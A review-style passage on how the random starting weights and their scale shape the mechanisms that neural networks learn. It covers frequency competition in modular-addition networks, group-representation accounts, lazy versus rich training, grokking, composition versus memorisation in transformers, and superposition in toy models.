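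The proof does not cover an ordinary random draw, which gives the frequencies unequal magnitudes as well as unequal misalignments. In simulations of this case, He and colleagues found that the frequency that comes to dominate typically starts with both a relatively large magnitude and a small misalignment. When they varied the two separately, a larger initial magnitude and a smaller initial misalignment each led to a larger magnitude after 10,000 steps.

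The square is also an unusual activation function. He and colleagues report that it often makes training unstable, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. Their main experiments use ReLU instead. A ReLU neuron that starts with one frequency k keeps it, apart from some leakage into multiples of k, and they calculate that the push towards the r-th multiple is weaker by a factor of about r². Another experiment gives indirect evidence that the theory carries over to ReLU. When they replaced ReLU in a trained network with the square or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance level for 23 answers. The network evidently relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, a property the square shares.

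With 512 neurons, all eleven frequencies appeared in the network. A new draw would therefore change which neurons carry which frequency, but the network would still use all eleven. Having all of them helps accuracy. In an idealised network with every frequency equally represented, the correct answer's score stands out from the rest by twice as much as the scores of the strongest wrong answers, 2x and 2y modulo p.

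The race alone leaves slower frequencies in the neuron, though they become relatively small. Weight decay removes them. He and colleagues trained another network on 75% of the sums with strong weight decay. It first memorised its training examples and only later succeeded on the held-out sums, a delay known as grokking. By the end of memorisation, around step 2,200, one frequency had begun to stand out in each neuron, with noise in the other frequencies. Weight decay then pruned those while the leading frequency kept growing, and the test loss dropped sharply.

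### Editing the starting weights

The theory predicts that changing the starting weights will change which frequency a network learns. Ding, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024), using a different kind of network. It looks up a 128-dimensional embedding for each of two input numbers modulo 59, concatenates the two embeddings and passes them through two layers of 100 neurons. Only three to five of the 29 possible circles typically survive in the trained embeddings, so in this network the random draw of starting weights can affect which features the whole network uses.

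Ding and colleagues measured the initial signal of each frequency, which is the squared size of its component in the untrained embeddings. They then trained 50 networks from the same starting embeddings, each with new random weights in the other layers and a new split of the data. They repeated this for ten sets of starting embeddings. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and its survival rate was 0.85.

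This figure describes rates over 50 runs, which average out much of the chance. A single run is harder to predict, since identical starting embeddings led to different surviving frequencies. Either the weights of the other layers or the data split could have caused the difference, because both changed at once. The equations above suggest that the other layers matter. The initial signal measures how large a frequency is in the embeddings, but not how well its phases match those of later weights. However, the equations may not apply here, because Ding and colleagues drew all starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, whereas the usual rule with c = 2 gives about 0.09 for a neuron with 256 inputs.

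A correlation could also arise if some other property of the starting weights made a frequency both large and likely to survive. Ding and colleagues therefore decomposed the starting embeddings into frequencies, enlarged or shrank one of them, put the embeddings back together and trained the network as before. The chosen frequency nearly always survived when it was much larger than the others and rarely survived when it was much smaller. Because the experimenters chose the change themselves, this is causal evidence that a frequency's initial size affects whether the network learns it.

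They also built starting embeddings in which two randomly chosen frequencies had sizeable signals and all others were close to zero. The frequency with the larger signal always survived, and the other survived more often the closer its signal was to the larger one. In some networks, a frequency that started with almost no signal also survived, so a large initial signal is not necessary.

A related experiment tested whether any two frequencies would suffice. The researchers first trained the network normally and noted which two frequencies ended up largest. They then removed all the other frequencies from the same starting embedding and trained again. The network reached a test loss of about 10⁻⁷ using only those two. When they kept two randomly chosen frequencies instead, training was harder and the network ended up with at least three. When they kept only one, even the strongest, others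 grew back and the network ended up with four. By symmetry, no single frequency is better than another for the task, so the advantage of the original pair must come from the particular starting weights and data, from how well the two frequencies work together, or from both.

Ding and colleagues also used the speed at which each signal changed in the first few steps. All signals shrink because of weight decay, and those that shrank more slowly were more likely to survive. A linear classifier given the signal and its change at step 4 separated surviving from lost frequencies with 83.8% accuracy. But if three to five out of 29 frequencies survive, always guessing that a frequency will be lost is right 83% to 90% of the time. Ding and colleagues don't report what share of the frequencies in the classifier's data survived, so we can learn little from its accuracy about how well the start of training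 predicts which ones survive. The edited embeddings are much stronger evidence than the classifier, which also used information from the first steps of training and not just the starting weights.

The number of circles that survive depends on other factors. It rose when Ding and colleagues increased the embedding dimension from 16 to 128 or increased p, and fell as they strengthened weight decay. With no weight decay, every frequency survived but the network did not generalise. The learning rule matters too. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared a reference rule with an altered one, called full credit equalization, on addition modulo 31. In five seeds for each rule, the researchers removed or kept frequencies in order of their strength in the first layer. Networks trained with either rule depended on their leading frequencies, but those trained with the altered rule spread the computation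 over more frequencies. Two networks may therefore use different numbers of frequencies because of their training settings, even if the random draw decides which frequencies they use.

Once several circles are growing, they may affect one another's growth. Ding and colleagues fitted the signals over the first 1,000 steps with linear equations in which each frequency's growth can depend on all the others. A version with very few non-zero interactions still followed the measured curves well, and some pairs of frequencies appeared to help each other while others competed. The theory that frequencies grow independently covers only the early stage, when weights are small, so it is compatible with these later interactions. But the interactions are inferred from a fit to observed curves, and no one has tested them by changing one frequency and measuring the effect on its supposed partner.

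### When the alternatives are not equally good

Relabelling makes all the frequencies interchangeable in addition modulo a prime, but other groups lack this symmetry. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as rotations of a clock hand or reorderings of a row of objects. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying matrices matches combining operations, and it is irreducible if it doesn't break down into smaller representations. Mathematicians can list the irreducible representations of any finite group. In modular addition, each circle corresponds to an irreducible representation whose matrices are rotations.

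Chughtai and colleagues, whose 50 networks for reorderings of five objects were discussed earlier, proposed one algorithm for all groups. The network looks up matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when c = ab. For rotations, this formula reduces to the cosine in the Clock logit.

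For five objects, there are six representations a network could learn, besides the trivial one that treats all reorderings alike. The smallest, called sign, records only whether a reordering amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. It is easy to learn but can't identify the answer alone. Across the 50 seeds, networks most often learned two representations, typically sign and a four-dimensional one called standard. Other networks learned more, or different ones. No relabelling turns sign into standard, so these alternatives need not be equally likely, and the results suggest that they aren't. A second four-dimensional representation appeared less often than standard, although Chughtai and colleagues calculate that it performs better for the same total size of weights. The probability that a random draw leads to a given representation therefore doesn't seem to depend on performance alone.

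The order in which networks learned representations also varied. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues examined most closely, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the standard representation around epoch 50,000. Sign consistently came first across seeds, but the others did not follow in strict order of size. They also trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each, and interpreted all of the networks as using the same algorithm with different representations. Architecture also affected the outcome, as transformers consistently learned fewer representations than MLPs despite having more parameters.

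*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of the race to any finite group. Its analysis covers a two-layer network that squares its inputs, trains on the full table of combinations and keeps each neuron's weight vectors at a fixed length. From almost every random start, each neuron learns a single irreducible representation. If the group is Abelian, meaning that the order of combination doesn't matter, the neuron almost surely learns the representation that is dominant at the start, and over many draws each representation is equally likely to be learned. This does not conflict with the uneven choices that Chughtai and colleagues found, because reordering objects is not Abelian.

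In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) dispute the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues propose, and conclude that the networks for five and six objects don't multiply matrices. In their account, each neuron tests a simple fact about the result, such as whether a given object ends up in a given place. One input moves the object to an intermediate place, and the other fills the final place from an intermediate place. The object reaches the final place exactly when the two intermediate places are the same.

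A neuron can check whether two places match by adding values. For example, it could assign 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places for one input and the negatives of those values for the other. If both places are number 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If they are numbers 2 and 4, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs more neurons with the signs reversed to catch those mismatches. Five objects and five places give 25 such tests, whose combined results identify each of the 120 reorderings. The reorderings that give the same result on a test form a coset, as numbers with the same remainder do. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to the cosets of some subgroup.

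The two accounts disagree about the intermediate steps of the computation, but both can fit much of the same data. A function that depends only on where one object goes, and that averages to zero, always lies within the standard representation, so the coset account would also predict the neurons that Chughtai and colleagues classify as standard. In one of their tests, removing the part of the activations associated with the standard version of ρ(ab) raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55. This does not settle which account is right, because a network that tests where objects end up also needs information about the combined reordering.

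The newer theory offers one way to connect the two accounts. At the end of training, each side of a neuron computes a number uᵀρ(a)v, where u and v are fixed vectors. If v singles out one object, this number depends only on where a moves that object, as in the coset tests that Stander and colleagues describe. If it doesn't, the neuron still uses the representation, but its values don't line up with those cosets. Coset neurons would then be a special case of a more general pattern. This connection comes from a model with squared activations, while the disputed networks use ReLU. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) also try to reconcile the accounts in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. The two teams disagree about whether the parts that vary with the random draw should be called representations or subgroups, but both report that several are available to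 a network.

### What untrained weights already contain

The idea that a learned circuit might already be present in the starting weights has a well-known predecessor in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019). Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large untrained network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's accuracy when trained on its own. To find one, they trained the full network, deleted its smallest weights and reset the rest to their starting values. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket, and He and colleagues borrow the name for their race between frequencies.

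The initial weights of a winning ticket in this sense are a good starting point, but the ticket still needs training to perform the task. Ding and colleagues add that Frankle and Carbin's method identifies the ticket only after training, whereas researchers can measure the circles in a modular-addition network before training starts. They also mention later work on subnetworks that perform well without any change to their weights. Someone still has to choose which connections to keep, and if they use the training data to choose, that choice supplies part of the solution.

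Ding and colleagues also froze the random embeddings and trained only the later layers. The test loss was much lower when the embedding dimension d was above p = 59 than when it was below. This is because 59 random vectors in 59 or more dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so a suitable weighted sum of their coordinates can give each number any chosen value. Two such sums, one for the cosine and one for the sine, produce a perfect circle of any frequency. All 29 circles are therefore "already there" in the untrained embeddings, but this is easy to misread, because every other assignment of values to the 59 numbers is there in the same sense, including useless ones. The later layers have to learn which sums to use, so the circle is mostly a result of their training.

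In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left the inner layers of transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input embeddings and the output layer. These transformers learned modular addition, ordinary decimal addition, bracket balancing and several kinds of recall. The untrained attention heads and neurons evidently perform enough varied operations for a suitable encoding to use. The trained parts still contribute a great deal. In modular addition, they can arrange the numbers on circles and convert the result into an answer, which are two of the main steps in the known methods.

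The two freezing experiments show that either the embeddings or the inner layers can stay random if training adapts the rest. A circuit that was already present would not need this adaptation. It would compute the answer before training, at least in some part of the network that one could identify without using the answers. The untrained networks of He and colleagues do not do this. Their neurons mix all eleven frequencies, the phases of their input and output weights are unrelated, and their accuracy is about 5%, close to the chance level for 23 answers. The random draw gives some frequencies a head start in these networks, but training still has to align their phases, strengthen them and remove the other frequencies.

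## How the scale of the initial weights decides whether features are learned

The theory of competing frequencies assumes that the weights start small. If they start large, a network may fit its training data using its initial random features instead of learning new ones. Researchers call this lazy training, because the weights barely move, and they call learning new features rich training. The same architecture can train either way, and a model with only two weights is enough to show why.

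### A model with two weights

Take the function f(x) = abx, where a and b are the weights of two layers with one neuron each and no activation function. The target is f(x) = x, so every pair with ab = 1 is a perfect solution. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, changes the weights as follows:

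da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so their difference, a² − b², stays constant throughout training. The starting weights therefore determine which of the many solutions training reaches.

When a and b both start at 0.01, the difference is 0 and both weights grow to 1, a hundred times their starting size. Growth is slow at first because each weight grows in proportion to the other, and both are small. The product ab takes about 4.6 time units to reach one half, then covers most of the remaining distance to 1 in the next two.

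If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the difference a² − b² is 100. The product ab reaches one half after only 0.007 time units, and training ends at a = 10.0005 and b = 0.1. Since a hardly changes, the model behaves like 10bx, a linear model with b as its only adjustable weight.

Large initial weights alone do not make training lazy. If a and b both start at 10, the output starts at 100 times its target, and both weights have to shrink to 1.

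### The general condition

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, extend this to almost any model. They compare a network with its linearisation, which treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights around their starting values. Training is lazy if the network and its linearisation stay close together until training stops. For squared error, this is guaranteed when the following quantity is far below 1:

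κ = (distance of the initial output from the target) × (curvature) / (slope)²

The slope measures how strongly the output responds to a change in the weights, and the curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights change. For the two-weight model, κ = |ab − 1|/(a² + b²). This is 0.01 when the weights start at (10, 0), about 0.5 at (10, 10) and about 5,000 at (0.01, 0.01). Training is always lazy when κ is small, but it can also be lazy when κ is large.

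Chizat and colleagues also prove that if a model's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a factor α, the distance the weights move over a fixed training time shrinks in proportion to 1/α. The gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation shrinks at the same rate. When α is large, the weights need to change only slightly to produce the required change in output, and over such a short distance the output is almost linear in the weights.

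One experiment trained a two-layer ReLU network to imitate a network of three neurons. When the starting weights were small, the trained network's neurons turned towards the directions of the three target neurons. With large starting weights, the neurons moved only slightly and did not find those directions, although the network still fitted the same training data. In a version with 100 input dimensions, the error on new inputs rose with the initialisation scale until it matched that of the linearised model. Image classifiers also became less accurate as training became lazier.

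### Width, depth and activation function

The effect of scaling the initial weights depends on the network's depth. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, where q is the number of layers. Doubling all weights therefore makes the output 4 times as large in a two-layer network and 1,024 times as large in a ten-layer one.

Width affects how much each neuron has to change, because many neurons can contribute to the same change in the output. Suppose a two-layer network adds up the contributions of m neurons and multiplies the sum by a factor s. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to change by about 1/(ms), if all the changes push the output the same way. The usual initialisation rule corresponds to s = 1/√m, so with 10,000 neurons each contribution needs to change by only about 0.01. With s = 1/m, each has to change by about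 1 at any width.

Chizat and colleagues prove that such networks become lazy as they get wider if ms grows without limit. This happens under the usual rule, even though wider networks start with smaller individual weights. The wide and narrow transformers in the attention-rate experiment may therefore have differed in how lazily they trained as well as in width.

Width-aware parametrisations are designed to remove this side effect. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) trace the best-known one, the maximal update parametrisation (μP), to the question of how each layer's starting variance and learning rate should depend on width so that activations and outputs keep changing by a constant amount in very wide networks. In a two-layer network, the answer amounts to using 1/m instead of 1/√m. Experimenters can use such a rule to keep the training regime roughly the same while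 they study how width affects mechanisms.

The activation function determines whether scale also changes the function that a network computes before training. In the ReLU network without added constants, larger weights stretch the output without changing its shape. Larger weights do change the shape when the activation is a sine, because sin(10x) has ten times as many waves as sin(x) over the same range. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues (2024) found that ReLU networks with random, untrained weights tended to compute simple functions at all weight sizes, while untrained networks with activations such as tanh or sine computed more complex functions as the weights grew. They conclude that a preference for simple functions comes from components such as ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation and is not a general property of neural networks. Initialisation scale probably affects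 the mechanism a ReLU network learns mainly through training, since it has little effect on the shape of the initial function.

### Balance between layers

Two networks with the same overall scale can still train differently if they divide that scale differently between their layers. To study this, Kunin and colleagues use a single neuron with several inputs, which computes a(w·x). The direction of the input weights w determines which property of the input the neuron measures, and the output weight a determines how much that property counts. With equal learning rates, training conserves

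δ = a² − |w|²,

which is the difference a² − b² from before, with several inputs. If the layers have different learning rates, these enter the formula too, so raising one layer's learning rate can have a similar effect to changing its starting scale.

When the input weights w are much larger than the output weight a, δ is strongly negative and learning happens in two stages. For δ = −100, uncorrelated inputs and a target of length 1, the output weight reaches the best fit that the current direction of w allows within a few hundredths of a time unit. Then w turns slowly towards the target, taking about 300 time units to reduce the angle between them from 84° to 26°. When the output weight is much larger than the input weights, w turns towards the target almost immediately.

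Kunin and colleagues call training lazy if the neural tangent kernel stays the same. This kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. By this definition, training is lazy in the second case, where the one-neuron linear model has a large output weight, because the kernel hardly changes. The neuron still learns a new direction, as w turns all the way to the target.

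With ReLU, turning w also changes which inputs activate the neuron, and this does change the kernel. Large output weights can then lead to fast, rich learning with little total movement of the weights. Kunin and colleagues demonstrated this with 50 ReLU neurons that learned from 20 examples generated by a three-neuron network. At the same small overall scale, the neurons aligned with the target directions when δ was 1 and showed no alignment when it was −1. In a larger version with 100 inputs, 1,000 examples and 16 seeds, the test loss was lowest for a small overall scale with relatively large output weights. (One caption calls this setting lazy, but the rest of the paper treats it as rich.)

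Later work makes it possible to set size and balance separately. To build two layers with a chosen imbalance λ, *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) uses the formulas

a = √((√(λ² + 4s²) + λ)/2)

b = √((√(λ² + 4s²) − λ)/2)

which give a² − b² = λ and ab = s, while another factor controls the overall size of the weights. With λ = 100 and s = 1, they return 10.0005 and 0.1, the end point of the lazy run in the two-weight model.

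### Delayed generalisation as a late change of regime

The two stages of the one-neuron model resemble grokking, the delay already seen in modular addition. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a grokking network first fits the training data with its initial features and learns better features only later. They name three conditions for the delay:

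- The initial features are poorly suited to the task.
- The training set is large enough for the network to generalise eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together.
- Training starts in the lazy regime.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes a fast phase of training that ends near the lazy solution, followed by a slow phase in which the weights drift towards the rich solution. Once the training loss is close to zero, something other than that loss has to keep the weights moving. Weight decay can start or speed up the slow phase.

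*Omnigrok* (2022) instead explains the delay between memorising and generalising by the total size of the weights. It argues that networks generalise best when this size is within a certain range. Above the range, training loss can be low while test loss is high, so a network that starts there can memorise its examples and then generalise only after its weights have shrunk. As this account predicts, multiplying the standard starting weights by a larger factor produced grokking in settings where it does not usually appear.

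Rescaling the weights makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, because it changes both the size of the weights and how lazy training is. Scaling only the output separates them. *Position* (2025), which analyses simple layered models, lists several changes that shorten or remove the delay: smaller starting weights, a smaller output factor, larger targets or smaller inputs. Only the first change reduces the starting weights, which suggests that their size matters less than the distance training has to cover relative to the network's scale. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight size and grokking as widely observed but the causal relationship as unclear.

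Kunin and colleagues tested how the balance of initial scales affects a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic. They divided the initial embeddings, which make up less than 6% of the parameters, by factors from 0.1 to 10 and multiplied the output by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. They trained each combination from five random initialisations for up to 30,000 steps. Starting with smaller embeddings made the network reach 99% test accuracy much sooner, so changing the scale of one small part can affect when the whole network generalises. The experiment measured only this timing, so it doesn't show whether the networks learned different mechanisms.

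### Composing rules or memorising pairs

*Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct evidence that initialisation scale can change a network's mechanism. Its transformers read a number x followed by two symbols that each stand for an operation: 1 adds 5, 2 adds 1, 3 subtracts 2 and 4 subtracts 8. For example, x followed by 1 and 2 should give x + 6. The sequence also contains irrelevant numbers.

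The four symbols form 16 ordered pairs. The researchers trained the networks on the correct result for 14 of them and on a deliberately wrong result for the pair (3, 4), x − 6 instead of x − 10. They left out the pair (4, 3). A network that composes the two operations should answer x − 10 for (4, 3), while one that ignores the order of the symbols should answer x − 6. Since addition gives the same result in either order, ignoring the order works for all the other pairs.

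Zhang and colleagues varied the depth and the scale of the starting weights in transformers with one attention head per layer. They drew each weight with a standard deviation of n^(−γ), where n is the number of inputs, so a higher γ gives smaller weights. The usual value is γ = 0.5. Networks with small starting weights tended to output x − 10, and those with larger ones x − 6. Deep networks with large starting weights did poorly even on their training pairs. The multi-head architecture of GPT-2 showed a similar trend over four runs.

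These results are better evidence of which answers training can reach than of how often it reaches them, because the researchers tried nine learning rates for each seed and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers. They then averaged these accuracies over three seeds.

The networks also differed internally. In a two-layer network that ignored the order of the two symbols, the first layer gathered both symbols at the last position and the second layer added the number x. Pairs such as (3, 4) and (4, 3) had nearly the same representation after the first layer. In a network that composed the operations, the first layer copied x to the positions of the two symbols, and the second layer combined the results at the last position. Different inputs with the same answer, such as 36 followed by (3, 3) and 30 followed by (2, 2), then produced nearly parallel vectors. These attention patterns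 and vector similarities suggest that the same architecture learned two different circuits, though they are weaker evidence than results from overwriting activations.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each method has to store. Composing requires four operations, while ignoring the order requires ten rules, one for each unordered pair. Small weights have to grow before a network can represent anything complicated, so starting with small weights should favour the method with fewer parts. In support of this, the networks that composed had neurons whose input weights lined up along a few directions (called condensation) and number embeddings arranged in numerical order. However, the count of four operations leaves out the wrong answer for (3, 4), which a composing network has to store as an exception.

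### A conflicting result

Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on standard language benchmarks, but there they changed weight decay together with scale, so the results cannot show how much scale contributes. In PrOntoQA, a test of multi-step deduction, they compared an exponent of 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.01 with an exponent of 0.7 and a weight decay of 0.1. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also recommends combining small weights with strong weight decay.

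Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, varied the initial weight scale and weight decay separately and found that small initial weights are not always better. In the task, eight symbols stand for random reorderings of 16 items, and a two-layer transformer of width 64 has to apply two of them in turn. The model trains on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of symbols and is tested on the other 19. Ali tried 36 combinations with three seeds each. Without weight decay, test accuracy was 13% to 17% at every scale. The best test accuracy, 90%, came from moderate weight decay and initial weights 0.8 times the usual size.

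Smaller starting weights also made the result depend more on the seed. In a separate experiment with 12 seeds per scale, all 12 networks reached at least 84% when the starting weights were 1.1 times the usual size, but only eight exceeded 50% at half the usual size. So even at a scale that suits composition on average, results can vary widely with the random draw of weights or other randomness in training.

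Ali's theoretical analysis offers a possible reason. In a simplified attention model, the composing part grows at a rate proportional to the square of the initialisation scale, while the memorising part's growth rate does not depend on the scale. Halving the initial weights would make the composing part grow at a quarter of the rate, so it might not finish within a fixed number of steps.

The conflict remains when both scales are expressed in the same notation. At width 64, half the usual size corresponds to an exponent of 0.67 in Zhang and colleagues' notation, close to the 0.7 they used as a small scale for PrOntoQA. However, the tasks are different. Applying random reorderings in a different order generally gives a different result, so Ali's networks could not use the shortcut of treating mirrored pairs alike.

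The timing of weight decay can also greatly affect whether a network composes or memorises. Ali kept the initialisation scale fixed and applied weight decay for only 5,000 of 20,000 steps. Average test accuracy was 15% when this period began at step 0, 61% when it began at step 100 and 93% when it began at step 400.

### Tests in language models

Language models have widths in the hundreds or thousands, so it matters whether an experimenter fixes the standard deviation or the exponent. Some common software uses a standard deviation of 0.02 at every width. The table compares this with the exponent rule.

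| Inputs per neuron | Standard deviation at γ = 0.5 | Standard deviation at γ = 1 | 0.02 as a multiple of the γ = 0.5 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.16 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 0.0013 | 0.55 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.00049 | 0.91 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.00012 | 1.81 |

A fixed value of 0.02 is therefore small for a narrow network and large for a very wide one. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, compared the two rules in models with 50 million to 0.8 billion parameters, using the same weight decay. The fixed value gave a lower loss in the smaller models, but its loss levelled off as the models grew, and the other rule did better in the larger ones.

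The benchmark gains are large, but the compared models differ in both γ and weight decay, so the results don't isolate the effect of γ. A model with 0.9 billion parameters scored 21.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with γ = 0.5 and a weight decay of 0.1. With γ = 1 and a weight decay of 1, it scored 40.2%. At 2.4 billion parameters, the score rose from 52.8% to 63.8%. Weight decay again increased tenfold, but γ increased only from 0.5 to 0.58, partly to keep training stable. Much of the larger model's gain could therefore come from weight decay.

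A follow-up by the same group, *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), isolates scale better. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 36 billion tokens and compared γ = 0.5 with γ = 1. The smaller starting weights lowered the loss by about 0.05 in the smallest model but by only 0.003 in the largest. The paper doesn't report variation across seeds, so the 0.003 difference could be noise.

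They attribute the shrinking benefit to two parts of the architecture, one of which is normalisation. This step adds a small constant, usually 10⁻⁵, to a vector's mean squared value and divides the vector by the square root of the sum. At width 2,048 and γ = 1, the initial mean square is only about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, much smaller than the constant, so the normalised vector has about 15% of its intended size. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹² reduced the loss by 0.038 at γ = 1 but by only 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

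Small starting weights also made the attention heads attend more to the first token, whatever it was. Adding a gate that can turn down each head's output reduced the loss by a further 0.047 at γ = 1, but by only 0.004 at γ = 0.5. With both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 22.5% at γ = 0.5 to 25.0% at γ = 1, and its GSM8K score rose from 2.7% to 7.6%. The design changes helped much more at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5, which shows that architecture and initialisation scale interact.

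The loss was lowest at γ = 1 and rose when a larger γ made the weights smaller still. This is consistent with the researchers' calculation that what the layers add to the residual stream is roughly n^(1−γ) times the size of the initial embedding, where n is the width. The two are about equal at γ = 1. At γ = 1.2 and width 2,048, the layers together add only about a fifth as much as the embedding, so the network starts out passing its input through almost unchanged.

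At γ = 1, the rows of the weight matrices first aligned along a few directions and later spread out again, which did not happen at γ = 0.5. The gains were concentrated on moderately to highly difficult tokens, many of which depend on earlier context, and Hang and colleagues interpret this as better reasoning. They did not trace any circuits, so it is unknown whether these language models switch from memorising to composing as the small transformers do.

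### Learned features need not be readable

In rich learning, a network adapts its features to the task, but this doesn't necessarily make them easy for people to understand. The kernel measure, for example, tracks how much a network's responses to training have changed, and an unintelligible mixture of features can change as much as a clear one. Solutions from larger starting weights can also be readable. Zhang and colleagues could follow the flow of information both in the transformers that ignored order and in those that composed.

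Kunin and colleagues came closer to testing readability in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They varied the starting size of the first layer's filters, the small grids of weights that scan an image, and turned off weight decay to keep it from affecting the comparison. Filters that started with smaller weights became smoother, as edge detectors tend to be, and all the networks had similar accuracy. (A caption gives the scaling factor the wrong way round, but the text and the description in words agree on this result.) Smaller initial weights can therefore make one layer easier to read without making the network more accurate. But smoothness is only a rough stand-in for readability, and it applies to filters that work directly on pixels, so the result is weak evidence about the features in deeper layers.

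## How activation functions, width and sparsity affect what single neurons represent

Pixel filters are easy to inspect because they can be displayed as small images. In deeper layers, it is natural to examine single neurons, but this works well only if a neuron is monosemantic, meaning it responds to one feature. Many neurons are polysemantic, responding to several unrelated features, such as cat heads and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) report in *Toy Models of Superposition* that some neurons in the models they have studied match one feature cleanly, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

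Two features may share a neuron because the network has too few neurons for all its features, or because chance in the starting weights put them there. Adding neurons is a natural remedy for a shortage, but it reduces chance overlaps only slowly, as the calculation below shows.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are dimensions, in overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy model that squeezes n numbers through m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct them. Each of the n numbers stands for a feature. It is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model computes

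h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The i-th column of W is the direction that represents feature i. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Training minimises the squared error between x′ and x, counting errors on important features more heavily.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. With W = (1, 0), the model keeps the first feature and drops the second. With W = (1, −1), it stores both in opposite directions on the same line. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then h = 1 and Wᵀh = (1, −1). ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which matches the input. If both features have the value 1, they cancel and the output is (0, 0).

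The better choice depends on how often the features are active together. Suppose they are equally important and each is active with probability p = 1 − S. If the model drops the second feature and always outputs that feature's average value, the expected loss is p/3 − p²/4. If it stores both, with b = 0, the expected loss is p²/3, because errors occur only when both are active.

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss if one feature is dropped | Loss if both share the dimension |
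|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Without ReLU, the −1 in the example above would remain in the output as an error. Elhage and colleagues explain that a linear model never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, an informal forum post, replaced the toy model's ReLU with 26 other activation functions and found that sigmoid extended superposition while tanh eliminated it. A likely reason is that tanh, unlike ReLU, lets negative values through.

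The toy model had two dimensions for five features of different importance, and its arrangement of them changed as sparsity increased. When the features were always active, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, so an active feature of strength 1 adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to the outputs of its two neighbours. A negative bias can push such small errors below zero, where ReLU removes them.

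Widening a model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of features that share each dimension. Elhage and colleagues found that when there are many more features than dimensions, doubling the number of dimensions roughly doubles the number of features the model learns, so the number of features per dimension stays about the same. It can fall only when few unrepresented features remain.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same model with equally important features. It distinguishes a partial phase, in which the model represents more than m features but not all n, from a full phase, in which it represents all n. If the features are also equally frequent, nothing in the task determines which ones a model in the partial phase leaves out. That must depend on the random initial weights or the training samples, as with the interchangeable frequencies in modular addition.

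### Why the neuron axes are special

A layer's activations form a vector, and each neuron is one axis of the space that contains it. Whether these axes are meaningful depends on what the network does to the vector next. If it applies only linear operations, one can rotate the activations and build the inverse rotation into the following weights without changing the outputs, so the original axes are no more meaningful than the rotated ones.

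An elementwise activation function, which acts on each neuron separately, removes this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 45°, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The function treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions, so a network may benefit from aligning its features with those axes. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a privileged basis, though they stress that this encourages features to align with neurons without guaranteeing it.

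The residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis in principle, because attention heads and neurons read from it and write to it through linear maps. A single coordinate is therefore no more likely to be meaningful than any other direction. Training can still favour some axes in practice, for example because the optimiser Adam scales the step for each weight separately. The hidden vector h in the toy model can also be rotated freely, since the ReLU comes only after Wᵀ.

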